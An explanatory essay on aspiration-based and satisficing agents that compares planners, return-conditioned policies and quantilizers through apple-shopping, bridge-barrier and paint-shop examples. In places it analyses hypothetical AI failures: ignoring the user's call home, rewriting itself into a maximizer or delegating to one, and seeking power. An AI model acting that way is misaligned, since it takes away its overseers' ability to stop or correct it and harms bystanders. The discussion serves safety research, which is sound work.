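Suppose the agent starts at home and can get apples only at the market. It can walk, take the bus or stay at home. Walking always gets it there. The bus arrives before closing time two times in three, and otherwise the agent comes home with nothing. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples.

Before acting, the agent works backwards from the end of the episode and calculates the lowest and highest average return it could still get from every situation and after every action. For an action, these are

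lowest(action) = average of [reward + lowest(next situation)]

highest(action) = average of [reward + highest(next situation)]

where the average runs over everything that could happen next. The range of a situation goes from the smallest "lowest" among its actions to the largest "highest". The market has a range of 3 to 6 apples, and home has a range of 0 to 6.

| Action at home | Lowest average | Highest average | Action's target if the user asks for 2.5 |
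|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent then repeats four steps until the episode ends.

1. Give each action a target of its own. This is the current target if it lies within the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of the range. (The last column of the table shows the result, and the operation is known as *clipping*.)
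2. Pick one action whose target is at or below the current target and one whose target is at or above it.
3. Take the higher action with probability p = (current target − lower action's target) ÷ (higher action's target − lower action's target), and the lower action otherwise. If the two targets are equal, any p will do.
4. See what happens. Work out how far up the action's range its target was, as a fraction λ, and set the new target at the same fraction of the new situation's range.

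Suppose the user asks for 2.5 apples and the agent chooses to randomize between staying at home and walking to the market. It walks with probability (2.5 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 5/6. Its new target at the market is 3, so it buys one pack of three. It comes home with three apples five times in six and with none otherwise, which averages 2.5.

If the agent instead picks the pair of staying at home and taking the bus, p is 1, because the bus alone can meet the target of 2.5. That target is a quarter of the way up the bus's range of 2 to 4, so if the bus arrives in time, the new target is a quarter of the way up the market's range of 3 to 6, which is 3.75. The agent then buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. Since it reaches the market only two times in three, it averages 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

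The agent aims for more than 2.5 after a successful bus ride to make up for the rides that fail. If it only subtracted the rewards received so far, as a return-conditioned policy does with its commanded return, it would arrive at the market with a target of 2.5, buy the minimum of three apples, and average only 2.

Step 1 could rescale the target into each action's range instead of clipping it, but the returns would vary more. Suppose an agent can buy at most one apple a day for two days and has a target of 1. With clipping, it buys an apple on exactly one of the days. With rescaling, it tosses a coin each day to decide whether to buy one, so it ends up with either no apples or two half the time.

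### Why the average comes out right

The theorem is that if the model is correct and the target lies between the lowest and highest expected returns that any policy can achieve from the starting situation, the agent's expected return equals the target. The agent can therefore meet every achievable target on average.

The proof works backwards from the end of the episode, where the only possible remaining return is 0 and the target is therefore 0 as well. Now suppose the theorem holds for every situation that could come next. Let L and H be the lowest and highest averages for the action the agent has chosen, and L′ and H′ those of the next situation. Step 4 sets the new target to (1 − λ)L′ + λH′, and by assumption the agent earns this much on average from there on. The expected return from the chosen action is then

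average of [reward + (1 − λ)L′ + λH′] = (1 − λ)L + λH

because L is the average of reward + L′, and H is the average of reward + H′. The right-hand side is the action's own target, since λ is the fraction that marks its place between L and H. Step 3 chooses p so that the targets of the two actions average out to the situation's target, which completes the proof. Step 2 always finds a suitable pair, because a situation's range starts at the lowest average of one of its actions and ends at the highest average of another.

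The theorem assumes that the model gives the right probabilities and average rewards, and that the agent always knows which situation it is in. It also assumes that there are finitely many situations and that the agent can never return to an earlier one. The designer can ensure this last condition by including the time in the description of each situation.

An agent can miss its target average if its plan relies on a part of the model that is wrong. If the bus really arrives only half the time, the agent that takes it averages 0.5 × 3.75 ≈ 1.9 apples instead of 2.5, and nothing in its decision rule corrects this. The agent that mixes walking with staying at home still averages 2.5, because it doesn't rely on the faulty part of the model.

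The user can also ask for a range, such as 2 to 3 apples. The agent then carries an interval from step to step in the same way, never widening it when it gives each action its target, and the theorem then guarantees that the expected return falls within the requested range. A range gives the agent more freedom because it can change any of its probabilities a little and still succeed, whereas averaging exactly 2.5 requires precise probabilities.

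If the range reaches up to the highest achievable return, the request amounts to "at least this much", and the agent starts out as a satisficer. Dima and colleagues point out that it may not stay one, because the range tends to shrink during the episode. If its upper end drops below the highest return still possible, the agent can no longer maximize.

### The climate lottery

The theorem would also hold for a much cruder agent that decides at random, at the start of the episode, whether to maximize or minimize the return. It sets the probabilities so that the average return equals the target. Asked for 2.5 apples, it buys six with probability 5/12 and otherwise stays at home.

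Suppose the same agent is asked to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature, and that it could cool the planet to 10 degrees below that level or heat it to 15 degrees above (these numbers are invented). If it causes an ice age with probability 0.6 and a runaway greenhouse effect with probability 0.4, the expected temperature is exactly the pre-industrial one, which satisfies the theorem.

An agent that randomized between the most extreme heating and cooling actions at every step, instead of once at the start, would probably end up closer to the target, but every action it took would still be extreme.

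The four-step planner is meant to avoid this by choosing intermediate actions, but it can still end up behaving the same way. Suppose one first move would keep the final temperature at least 1 degree below the target and another would keep it at least 2 degrees above. If the agent picks these two, it takes the cooling move with probability 2/3 and the heating move with probability 1/3. After the cooling move, its target is the highest temperature it can still reach, so it acts exactly like a maximizer, and after the heating move it acts like a minimizer.

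The designer can reduce this risk by calculating the ranges from two moderate policies instead of the maximizing and minimizing ones. An agent whose target ends up at one end of a range then follows a moderate policy. The proof still holds for any target between the two policies' average returns, but the agent can no longer meet targets outside that narrower range.

The lottery is possible because disasters in one direction cancel out disasters in the other. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, address a similar kind of averaging, in which low costs early on or in some runs make up for high costs elsewhere. They give the agent a separate cost and limit its expected future cost after every history the agent could reach, not just at the start. If that cost measured harm to people, the agent could not begin an ice age, because the expected cost would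 exceed the limit as soon as the ice age was under way.

Their agent also passes a target from step to step, as a pair of values for reward and cost, and its average reward and cost match the pair exactly. One of their examples shows why the agent needs to carry the target. An agent starts in one of two places with equal probability and then always moves to a third, where it can earn a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The limit on expected cost is 0 from the first starting place and 1 from the second. If the agent looks only at where it is now, it must never take the reward, because it might have started in the first place. If it still has its target, it can tell where it started and take the reward only when it came from the second place, which is half the time.

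Gan and Mandal show that finding even a roughly optimal policy without such a memory is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. Their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with memory in a reasonable time. They use it to maximize reward within the cost limits, so it produces a moderate agent only if the user picks a lower target for the reward.

### Asking for several things at once

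A request that covers more than one quantity can also rule out the lottery. SatisfIA's example is a climate agent that should keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. Either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect would presumably wreck the economy, so no lottery between them would meet the GDP condition.

Dima and colleagues extended the planner to such requests. The user gives a *convex* set of acceptable averages, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The agent's ranges become regions with one dimension per quantity.

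These regions can have complicated shapes, so the planner uses a simpler region inside each one. Suppose apples cost one euro each and the bus costs three. Staying at home costs nothing and gives no apples. Walking and buying two packs gives 6 apples for 6 euros, and taking the bus with the same plan gives 4 apples for 7 euros on average. These three points are the corners of a triangle, and by mixing the three policies the agent can reach any average inside it, such as 3 apples for 4 euros. With d quantities, the planner needs d + 1 such *reference policies*, and the region is a simplex, the d-dimensional version of a triangle.

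In each situation, the planner picks one candidate action for every corner of the situation's simplex, choosing among actions that can move the average from the centre of the target set towards that corner. It picks one more candidate freely from all available actions. For each candidate, it shifts a copy of the target set, shrinking it if necessary, until the copy fits into that action's simplex. It then calculates probabilities for the candidates that keep the overall average inside the target set, giving the free candidate as much probability as possible. Once the agent sees what happens, it maps the corners of the action's simplex onto those of the new situation's simplex. This mapping serves the same purpose as the fraction λ. With a single quantity, the whole procedure amounts to mixing the free action with another that pulls the average back in the opposite direction.

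The computation needed to choose an action at each step grows in proportion to the number of actions. If the target set is itself a simplex, it also grows with at most the fourth power of the number of quantities, so doubling that number multiplies the computation by up to 16. The number of possible situations doesn't affect it.

Before the episode, the planner has to go through every possible transition once for each reference policy it tries. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how many policies it needs to try. They tested it in 1,000 random environments for each number of quantities d from one to eight, and the average number of policies tried was always below 2d + 1, or 17 for eight quantities.

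This takes much less computation than comparing whole policies, since a task with 20 situations and three actions in each has 3.5 billion policies. But many real tasks have too many situations to go through. If 50 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are about 10¹⁵ possible situations. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* suggests breaking a large task into levels of smaller ones. Another idea is to learn the ranges from experience, though in *Aspiration-based Q-learning* this fell short in more complex settings because it needs accurate estimates.

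### Choosing among the actions that meet the target

Many different policies usually meet the same target, and the planner's safety depends on which one it follows. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for picking the candidate actions.

One is low variance. In the market example, walking five times in six gives an average return of 2.5 apples with a standard deviation of 1.1, whereas taking the bus gives the same average with a standard deviation of 2.1. The planner can calculate the variance backwards from the end of the episode, much like the ranges, as long as it knows how it will act later.

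A second criterion is the *disordering potential* of a situation, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from there if it tried to, or if something inside it failed. It is the entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, of the course of events under the policy that makes the entropy as large as possible. The formulas are

D(situation) = log of the sum of e^D(action) over the available actions

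D(action) = average of [−log *P*(next situation) + D(next situation)]

At the market, the agent has two options with no further consequences, so D is log 2. Walking therefore also has a value of log 2. Taking the bus has a value of log 3 because the agent could make three outcomes equally likely: missing the market, buying one pack and buying two. Staying at home has a value of log 1, or zero. A low value means little can go wrong from there, whatever the agent does next.

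The planner can also prefer actions that resemble a *default policy*, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks. Dima and colleagues measure the difference from this policy using the KL divergence.

A designer might want the agent simply to take the action with the best score on these criteria. Dima and colleagues advise against it, because the criteria are rough measures of safety and minimizing them would bring back the problem that the planner was supposed to solve. If the combined score left out some kind of harm, the agent would look for the action with the lowest score regardless of that harm. They suggest a random choice in which the probability of each action is proportional to

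e^(−β × score)

where a lower score is better and β sets how strongly the scores count. Suppose the user asks for 3.5 apples, which either walking or the bus can provide, and the score is the disordering potential. With β = 1, the agent favours walking over the bus by 3 to 2. With β = 10, it favours walking by about 58 to 1, which is close to plain minimization. The designer can also fix the odds between the best and worst actions directly, say at 10 to 1, and calculate β from that.

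Heitzig's later work keeps the soft choice but moves back towards an objective. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) defines a measure of people's long-term power, based on how many different goals they could attain, and has the AI softly maximize it. SatisfIA's earlier working hypothesis was that no powerful AI should be allowed to maximize any function of the state of the world. Soft maximization follows that rule only while β is low enough.

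### Nothing ties the planner to what people do

Dima and colleagues also see random choice as a safety measure in itself, since an action picked at random is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. This is true if harmful actions are rare among those that meet the target. But unless the designer adds a reference behaviour, the planner starts from whatever actions the model contains, without the low starting probability that a quantilizer gives to actions people rarely take.

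Suppose the model lists five ways to get ten apples, one of which is to strip the neighbour's tree, and the planner chooses among them with equal probability. It strips the tree in one week out of five, compared with one in fifty for the policy that copies the ten-apple weeks. If the designer had listed stripping the tree with a ladder and stripping it by climbing as separate actions, the planner would strip it in one week out of three. The planner also gives an option that nobody has ever tried the same probability as an ordinary one, such as walking to the market.

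Adding a default policy makes unusual actions less likely but doesn't limit the amplification factor, because the planner still has to meet its target. Suppose people walk to the market 99 times in 100 and stay at home once. To average 2.5 apples by mixing these two actions and buying one pack per trip, the agent has to stay at home one time in six, about 17 times as often as people do.

Unlike staying at home, driving round the barrier of a closed bridge is harmful. The bridge closes one day in ten, and a driver who doesn't go round the barrier then delivers nothing instead of 100 parcels. The planner can therefore average between 90 and 100 parcels a day. If the user asks for 90, the agent never drives round the barrier, and the neighbourhood is safer than it was with human drivers. If the user asks for 91, the agent's target on reaching a closed bridge is 10, so it drives round the barrier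 on one closed day in ten, ten times as often as people did. At 95 it does so on half of the closed days, and at 100 on all of them.

Unlike a return-conditioned policy, the planner can show the user the range of 90 to 100 before the first trip, so the user knows that 91 is not an easy request. But the user can't tell from the range that the last ten parcels depend on driving round a barrier. To find that out, they would have to look at the policy itself or add barrier crossings to the request as a second quantity with a limit of zero.

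## Deciding whether the target must be met every time or on average

A user who asks for a return of 50 may want every episode to return about 50, or may care only about the average over many episodes. An agent that alternates between returns of 0 and 100 satisfies a user who cares about the average, but none of its episodes returns 50.

The Decision Transformer subtracts each reward from the commanded return and conditions its next action on the remainder, which pushes each episode towards the target. The aspiration-based planner rescales its target instead, and its theorem guarantees only that the average return meets the target.

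### Subtracting and rescaling

*Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023) compares the two methods and states two conditions that an agent's targets should satisfy as they change from step to step. The targets should be *consistent*, meaning that the next reward plus the next target equals the current target on average, and *feasible*, meaning that each target lies between the lowest and highest average return the agent can still get. If both conditions always hold, the agent's average return equals its original target. Subtraction is always consistent, but it can produce a target that isn't feasible.

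In Dumas's example, an agent with a target of 10 receives a first reward of either 15 or 1, with equal probability. After a reward of 15, the remaining target is −5. No action can take points away, so the episode ends at 15. After a reward of 1, the remaining target is 9, so the agent takes an action worth 9 and ends at 10. Its average return is (15 + 10)/2 = 12.5.

Rescaling avoids this by lowering the target after the small reward to make up for the excess after the large one. Suppose that after a reward of 1 the agent can also stop and collect nothing more. The average return ranges from (15 + 1)/2 = 8 to (15 + 10)/2 = 12.5, and the target of 10 is 4/9 of the way up. After a reward of 1, the agent can get between 0 and 9 more, and 4/9 of the way up that range is 4, so it takes the action worth 9 with probability 4/9. Episodes that start with a reward of 1 then return 5 on average, and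 the overall average is (15 + 5)/2 = 10.

The rescaling agent gets the average right but typically ends further from 10 in individual episodes. It ends at exactly 10 in only 22 percent of episodes, ends at 1 in 28 percent, and misses by 5 points on average. The subtracting agent ends at exactly 10 half the time and misses by 2.5 points on average. Its average of 12.5 is a failure only if the user wanted the average to be 10. A user who wanted each episode to end as close to 10 as possible should prefer subtraction.

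A Decision Transformer may do worse than Dumas's subtracting agent, which knows all the rewards in advance. If nobody in the log ever lost points, the Decision Transformer has no examples that match a commanded return of −5.

### Back to the closed bridge

The two methods also differ in how much harm they do after bad luck. In the delivery example, the bridge closes one day in ten, and the only way to deliver parcels on those days is to drive round the barrier. People drive round it on one closed day in 100 and deliver an average of 90.1 parcels a day.

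Suppose the user asks for an average return of 90.1. The planner can average anything from 90 to 100, so the target is 1 percent of the way up the range. At a closed bridge the range is 0 to 100, so the new target is 1. The planner therefore drives round the barrier on 1 percent of closed days, the same rate as in the log.

If the planner subtracted rewards instead, it would reach the closed bridge with its whole target of 90.1 left, because it hasn't delivered anything yet. To average 90.1 from there, it would have to drive round the barrier on 90.1 percent of closed days.

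An agent that tries to land every episode as close to the target as possible is even more dangerous. It always drives round the barrier, because that misses the target by 9.9 parcels and going home misses it by 90.1.

| Driver | Closed days on which it drives round the barrier | Average parcels a day |
|---|---|---|
| People in the log | 1% | 90.1 |
| Rescaling planner, target 90.1 | 1% | 90.1 |
| Subtracting planner, target 90.1 | 90.1% | 99.0 |
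| Agent that minimizes its distance from 90.1 | 100% | 100 |
| Return-conditioned policy, commanded return 100 | 100% | 100 |

The rescaling planner makes dangerous trips at the same rate as people without imitating them. On a closed day it has only two options, so only one mix of them averages 90.1 parcels. Each additional 0.1 parcels a day requires one more dangerous trip in every 1,000 days, so a target of 90.2 doubles the rate. The user therefore has to know people's average, which is lower than the 100 parcels they deliver on most days.

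### An average of 50 made of zeros and 5,000s

An agent can meet an average of 50 with a return of 5,000 in 1 percent of episodes and nothing in the rest. The average limits such extremes a little. If returns are never negative, then by Markov's inequality the chance of a return of x or more is at most 50/x, so a return of 5,000 has at most a 1 percent chance. But a proxy return is least reliable at extreme values, and one episode with 5,000 apples may do far more damage than a hundred episodes with 50 each.

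A limit on the variance gives much better protection. If the average is 50 and the standard deviation is at most 10, Cantelli's inequality implies that a return of 5,000 or more happens in at most about one episode in 245,000. The planner of Dima and colleagues can enforce this limit because it handles several quantities at once. The designer adds the running total T to the description of each situation and tracks the squared total as a second quantity, which a reward of r increases by 2Tr + r². The user then asks for an average total of 50 and an average squared total of at most 50² + 10² = 2,600. But the planner then has many more situations to go through, because the same place with a different running total counts as a different situation.

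The user can also ask for a band, such as a return between 40 and 60 in at least 95 percent of episodes. The planner can treat this as another quantity, which is 1 if the episode ends inside the band and 0 otherwise. Even if the average must also be 50, the band still allows a return of 5,000 in about one episode in 400, because it doesn't limit returns in the other 5 percent.

For a return-conditioned policy, the designer can replace the fixed total with a quantile. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) does this for a policy that sends notifications, because subtracting the rewards already earned from a fixed target can push the commanded return outside a reasonable range. The network uses the episode so far to predict quantiles of the remaining return, and the policy conditions on the chosen quantile. If the user chose the median,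 a policy at the closed bridge would condition on 0, which is what the median driver earned there, and go home. If the user chose any quantile above the 99th percentile, it would condition on 100 and drive round the barrier. The user no longer controls the total, but the requested return always stays within the range people achieved in the same situation.

### Weekly shopping and single tasks

Meeting the target on average is usually enough for a task that repeats, as long as the returns don't vary too much. Suppose a household eats ten apples a week and likes to keep five in reserve. Each Monday it can ask for ten apples plus however many are missing from the reserve, so a bad week raises the next request. If the weekly return has a standard deviation of 5, the average over 100 weeks will typically be within about half an apple of the target. For the agent that returns 5,000 or nothing,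 the standard deviation is almost 500, so the average will typically be off by about 50, which is as large as the target.

In the comments on *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a reply argues that an agent will meet its goals on average even across many different tasks, provided that returns are bounded and the chance events are sufficiently independent. The argument fails if an irreversible accident can happen, because there may be no later episodes to make up for it.

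The average means little for a single task. A doctor who wants to give a patient 50 milligrams of a drug can't use an agent that gives either nothing or 100 milligrams with equal probability. The doctor should ask for a narrow band, because missing the target is harmful. At the closed bridge, the harm comes from the agent's efforts to avoid a miss, and a user who insists on 100 parcels every day makes things worse. Some tasks have both problems, and for those the user can specify an acceptable way to fail, such as stopping and calling for help, and count it as meeting the request.

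### Experiments with agents that learn their values

The planner's theorem assumes a correct model of the world. Dumas tried to do without one by modifying Q-learning, a method that estimates each action's average future return from experience and normally picks the action with the highest estimate. The experiments used the version with a neural network, called DQN, on three small tasks:

- The agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines with noisy payouts.
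- In a boat race on a grid, the agent earns 3 points for crossing an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 for any other move.
- In an empty room, the agent earns a reward only when it reaches the exit.

Dumas scaled the rewards so that a maximizing agent would earn 1, and averaged most results over 10 training runs with 100 test episodes each.

The simplest agent had no overall target and, at every step, aimed for a value a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest to the highest estimate. Its return grew in proportion to λ on the slot machines, but seemed to grow with the square of λ in the boat race. Dumas gives an example of how this can happen. If the agent reaches a good position with probability λ and then collects 20λ points there, it averages 20λ² points. At λ = 1/2, it averages 5 points, a quarter of the maximum. To get a chosen return, the user therefore has to measure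 how return depends on λ in that task before setting it.

Dumas then gave the agent an overall target and compared rescaling with subtraction. One setting controlled the mix of the two methods, and Dumas tested each combination of settings with ten targets. The agent came close to its targets only when it relied mostly on subtraction.

Rescaling did badly because it needs accurate value estimates. An ordinary Q-learning agent only has to rank the actions correctly, but a rescaling agent has to know how far apart the lowest and highest returns are and where the target lies between them. Early in training, the estimates were too low. Suppose the planner at the bridge estimated that it could average between 80 and 90 parcels when the true range was 90 to 100. If a user asked for 90, the planner could meet the target safely, but it would treat 90 as the highest return it could get and drive round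 the barrier on every closed day.

Something similar happened on the slot machines, where Dumas had modified the rescaling rule to make it less pessimistic. The agent learned to start each episode by maximizing, whatever the target. Later in training, it began to avoid rewards towards the end of the episode, until its average return came close to the target. A designer who checked only the average would have missed that the agent still maximized early in each episode.

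Subtraction tolerates such errors better because it uses the rewards the agent has actually received. If the agent collects too much early on, its remaining target falls to zero and it stops. This works only if the agent can still stop, which is why subtraction fails in the example with a first reward of 15.

In a third design, Dumas trained two agents separately, one with a low λ and one with a high λ, and used their values as the ends of the range. The user can then change the target without retraining. After 100,000 training steps, both agents had settled on their final behaviour, but their value estimates were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling did as well as subtraction on the slot machines and in the boat race, while subtraction had not improved. The design did poorly in the empty room. Dumas did not test why, but suspects that the low agent learned mostly about the corner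 where it stayed and the high agent mostly about the way to the exit, so their values didn't fit together.

These results show that rescaling is harder to learn, but not that subtraction is better in general, because the tasks contain little of the kind of luck that makes subtraction fail. Dumas also calculated the error scores from average returns alone, so the scores don't show how far the returns of single episodes were from the target.

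Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, trained an agent to come close to the target in every episode. The agent estimates the whole distribution of future returns for each action, not just the average. It takes the running total of rewards minus the target as an input and picks the action with the smallest expected distance from the target. The same trained agent can be used for many targets.

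In a small grid with rewards of 2 in one corner and −1 in another, the agent missed targets between −8 and 7 by 0.15 or less on average. In the Atari game Pong, with episodes cut to 25 seconds and later points counting for less, it missed targets between −4 and 2 by 0.14 to 0.29. But when the target was 4, it averaged only 2.26, probably because the training data contained too few episodes with scores that high. To get these results in Pong, Ávila Pires and colleagues had to relabel the recorded moves with many different running totals, so that the agent learned what to do both ahead of and behind its target.

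In another experiment, they trained an agent to care only about how far its return exceeded a threshold. Once bad luck had put the threshold out of reach, every action was equally good by that measure, so the agent moved at random. A designer who rewards an agent only for reaching a target should expect the same, because an agent that can no longer reach the target has no reason to prefer a harmless action to a harmful one.

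### Agents that make sure of the target

A commenter on *Aspiration-based Q-learning* worried that a very powerful agent would "try unreasonably hard" to get the requested number of apples, with harmful side effects. The reply was that the agent only aims to get that number on average over many trials, so it doesn't maximize its chance of getting exactly that number in any one trial.

Whether an agent must meet its target every time or only on average affects how it handles shortages and interruptions. Suppose a user asks for ten apples a week, and the market has apples nine weeks out of ten. An agent that wants exactly ten every week has a reason to order from other shops in case the market runs out. An agent that only needs to average ten can buy an average of 11.1 in the weeks when the market has apples. Similarly, if the user calls the agent home early in one week out of 20, an agent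 that needs ten every week has a reason to ignore the call, while the other agent can aim for about 10.5 in the remaining weeks.

But aiming for an average doesn't make the agent avoid drastic steps either. The planner has no preference between buying a few more apples and ignoring the call unless the designer gives it one. If the user asks for the highest achievable average, the planner has to take every step that raises the average, including ignoring the call if that brings in more apples.

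Limits on variance or reliability bring back some of the pressure to make success certain, and stricter limits bring back more. The planner can deliver 100 parcels on 90 percent of days without ever driving round the barrier. If the user requires 95 percent, it has to drive round the barrier on half of the closed days, and if the user requires 99 percent, on nine closed days out of ten. A safe limit is therefore one that careful people already meet by ordinary means. The agent should also only have to stay within the limit, not minimize its variance, because an agent that does always has a reason to make success a little more certain.

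The commenter also suggested that people could inspect the finished policy before using it, since it doesn't change during use. The reply agreed that this could work for policies simple enough for people to understand, and proposed that in harder cases another AI could try to prove the policy unsafe.

The objection applies differently to an exact return-conditioned policy, which takes drastic steps only where people in the log took them, such as driving round the barrier at the closed bridge. The designer can make such steps rarer by including honest failures in the request. If the request is for a return of either 100 or 0, every day in the log qualifies, and the policy drives round the barrier only as often as people did. But it then delivers no more parcels than people did, and if some drivers in the log earned 0 by staying in bed, it would copy them too.

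## Choosing between behaviours that reach the same target

An agent can usually meet a request in several ways, some much worse than others. Which one it chooses depends on the type of agent. For a return-conditioned policy, the choice depends on the log; for a satisficer, on the order of search; and for an aspiration-based planner, on a criterion the designer wrote. A quantilizer combines a ranking with the log.

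### One decision under every design

Suppose an agent runs a paint shop one day at a time, and the return is the day's profit. Every morning it can do steady work, gamble on a batch of stock, or pour waste solvent into the river instead of paying to have it collected. The profit doesn't include the damage to the river. Suppose also that we have a log of what people did.

| Option | Share of the log | Possible returns | Average return |
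|---|---|---|---|
| Steady work | 30% | 50 half the time, 40 or 60 a quarter of the time each | 50 |
| Gamble | 60% | 50 or −100, even odds | −25 |
| Shortcut | 10% | always 50 | 50 |

People averaged 5 a day, because the gambles lost so much. The user now asks each agent for 50.

| Agent | Steady work | Gamble | Shortcut | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return-conditioned policy, exactly 50 | 27% | 55% | 18% | 9 |
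| Return-conditioned policy, at least 50 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 14 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.4, ranked by expected return | 75% | 0% | 25% | 50 |
| Satisficer, level 50 | all or none | 0% | none or all | 50 |
| Planner, lowest variance | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50 |
| Planner, closest to the log | 75% | 0% | 25% | 50 |

As in the earlier gambling game, the policy conditioned on exactly 50 keeps betting, because steady work and the gamble each return 50 half the time. It loses 100 on 27 percent of days, compared with 30 percent in the log. The shortcut returns 50 every time, so its share of days nearly doubles. Asking for at least 50 helps a little, because steady days that earned 60 now count too.

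The quantilizer ranks actions by average return, so it excludes the gamble. Steady work and the shortcut make up exactly the best 0.4 of the log, and the quantilizer keeps their original three-to-one ratio. It earns far more than the conditioned policies but pollutes the river more often. Compared with the policy asked for at least 50, it earns 36 points more a day and dumps solvent on 9 more days in 100. If one day's dumping does more than 400 points' worth of damage, the conditioned policy is the better choice.

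The result also depends on the fraction q. With q at 0.4, the order of the two best options makes no difference, because both fall within the top 40%. With q at 0.1, a model that overestimates the shortcut's average by a fraction of a point ranks it first, and the quantilizer then takes it every day.

The satisficer picks either steady work or the shortcut, whichever it checks first. If it checks the options alphabetically, it rejects the gamble, accepts the shortcut and stops before checking steady work.

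The planner told to minimize variance always takes the shortcut, ten times as often as people did. The harmful option happens to be the most predictable one here, so a sensible preference for low variance leads to it. Minimizing disordering potential gives the same result, since the shortcut can end in only one way and steady work in three. The weighted random choice that Dima and colleagues recommend helps only if the weighting is weak. With variance as the score, the planner takes the shortcut 62 percent of the time when β is 0.01 and 99 percent when it is 0.1.

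The planner that must stay close to the log has to give up the gamble, because no option averages more than 50 to offset the gamble's losses. The mix of the remaining options with the smallest KL divergence from the log keeps their three-to-one proportion, so this row matches the quantilizer's. They match only because the example has just two different averages. With more averages, the closest mix that reaches the target weights options exponentially by their average return, so it lacks the quantilizer's ceiling.

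### Changing the log and changing the criterion

Suppose people had taken the shortcut on 1 percent of days and gambled on 69 percent. The policy conditioned on exactly 50 would then take the shortcut 2 percent of the time. A quantilizer that keeps steady work and the shortcut would take it 3 percent of the time. The planner that minimizes variance would still take it every day, even if nobody had ever tried it, as long as the model of the world included it.

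If the log stays the same but the shortcut returns 30 or 70 with even odds, the quantilizer still takes it a quarter of the time. The planner that minimizes variance switches to steady work every day, even though the shortcut damages the river as much as before. The quality of an agent's behaviour therefore depends on the data when the agent inherits that behaviour, and on the criterion when it selects it.

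Improving the data is hard because removing one bad behaviour raises the share of the others. If the designer deletes the shortcuts from the original log, the policy conditioned on a return of exactly 50 gambles 67 percent of the time, and its average return falls from 9 to 0. If the designer deletes the gambles instead, the average rises to 50, but the policy takes the shortcut 40 percent of the time.

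### Why nothing stops a satisficer from becoming a maximizer

A capable program has more options than the three in the paint shop. It might rewrite its own decision rule, or write a second program and let that run the shop. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) argues that this gives a satisficer an easy way to reach any level it is able to reach. On average, a maximizer scores at least as high as a satisficer would in the same position. A satisficer with a plan for reaching its level can therefore also reach it by becoming a maximizer, which is easier if the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple. Armstrong allows an exception where others punish the agent for being a maximizer, but otherwise expects satisficers to be as dangerous as maximizers unless the designer manages to ban every variant of this step.

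The title is slightly overstated. As commenters objected, a satisficer that already expects to reach its level has no reason to seek a change. But it also has no reason to avoid one, which is enough to create the safety problem.

One commenter found a case where a satisficer needs to change. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips, takes part in a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. Sally knows that after a win she would accept the nine, because nine is enough for her. Her average is therefore (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below the nine she wants. A maximizer would refuse the nine and average (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally can reach an average of nine only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

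Another commenter replied that an agent which chooses a whole strategy in advance would plan to refuse the nine and would not need to rewrite itself. The aspiration-based planner also never has Sally's reason to rewrite itself, because its target changes with the result of the toss. Its range before the toss is 8.5 to 9, so a target of 9 is at the top, and after a win its target moves to the top of the new range, which is 10. If the user had asked for 8.75, the target after a win would be 9.5, and the planner would choose between nine and ten with equal probability.

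Some of the obvious repairs to the satisficer cause new trouble.

- The designer could require the agent to keep its expected score above the level from then on. According to a reply under Armstrong's post, the agent would blind itself or switch itself off once it got there, because its expectation can't fall if no new information arrives.
- The designer could stop counting paperclips beyond the ninth in every outcome. Without this cap, a satisficer with a level of 9 would accept a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰ of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is 10. With the cap it would refuse, but an agent that wants its nine as surely as possible is back to ordering from six shops in case five fail to deliver.
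- The designer could set an upper limit as well, so that the agent is content only while it expects between 8 and 11 paperclips. Becoming an ordinary maximizer would then push the expected number too high.

In the last suggestion, the commenter set limits on the expected number of paperclips, so an agent that expects 9.5 gains nothing by becoming more certain of it. This is essentially what the aspiration-based planner does. Armstrong dismissed the suggestion as a maximizer with a bounded utility function. He would be right if the limits applied to the number of paperclips the agent ends up with, because the agent would then gain from every increase in the chance of landing between them.

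An upper limit on the average doesn't rule out maximizers. A planner asked for an average of 9.5 could start a maximizer with a small probability and otherwise do nothing, and the average would still be 9.5. The SatisfIA project acknowledges that an agent may delegate maximizing to another agent, and that its designs would need a further rule against causing other agents to maximize, which it has left for later.

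### Which decision rules tend towards power

Armstrong's argument is about one particular option. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) examines more generally how often a decision rule leads an agent to stay active and keep its options open. The paper counts an agent as seeking power when it moves towards situations from which it could achieve many different goals. An earlier theorem by Turner and others covered only agents that act optimally, and this paper extends it to satisficers and some quantilizers.

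The simplest example comes from Pac-Man. The player can let a ghost catch him, or survive and finish with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent values these three endings at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximizer lets the ghost catch it only when that ending is worth 10, which is true in two of the six possible orders.

Turner and Tadepalli define a satisficer as an agent that picks with equal probability among all options whose expected value reaches its level. With a level of 3, it picks between the endings worth 10 and 5. In two of the six orders, the ghost is worth 0 and the agent always survives. In the other four, it survives half the time. On average it survives two-thirds of the time, the same as the maximizer.

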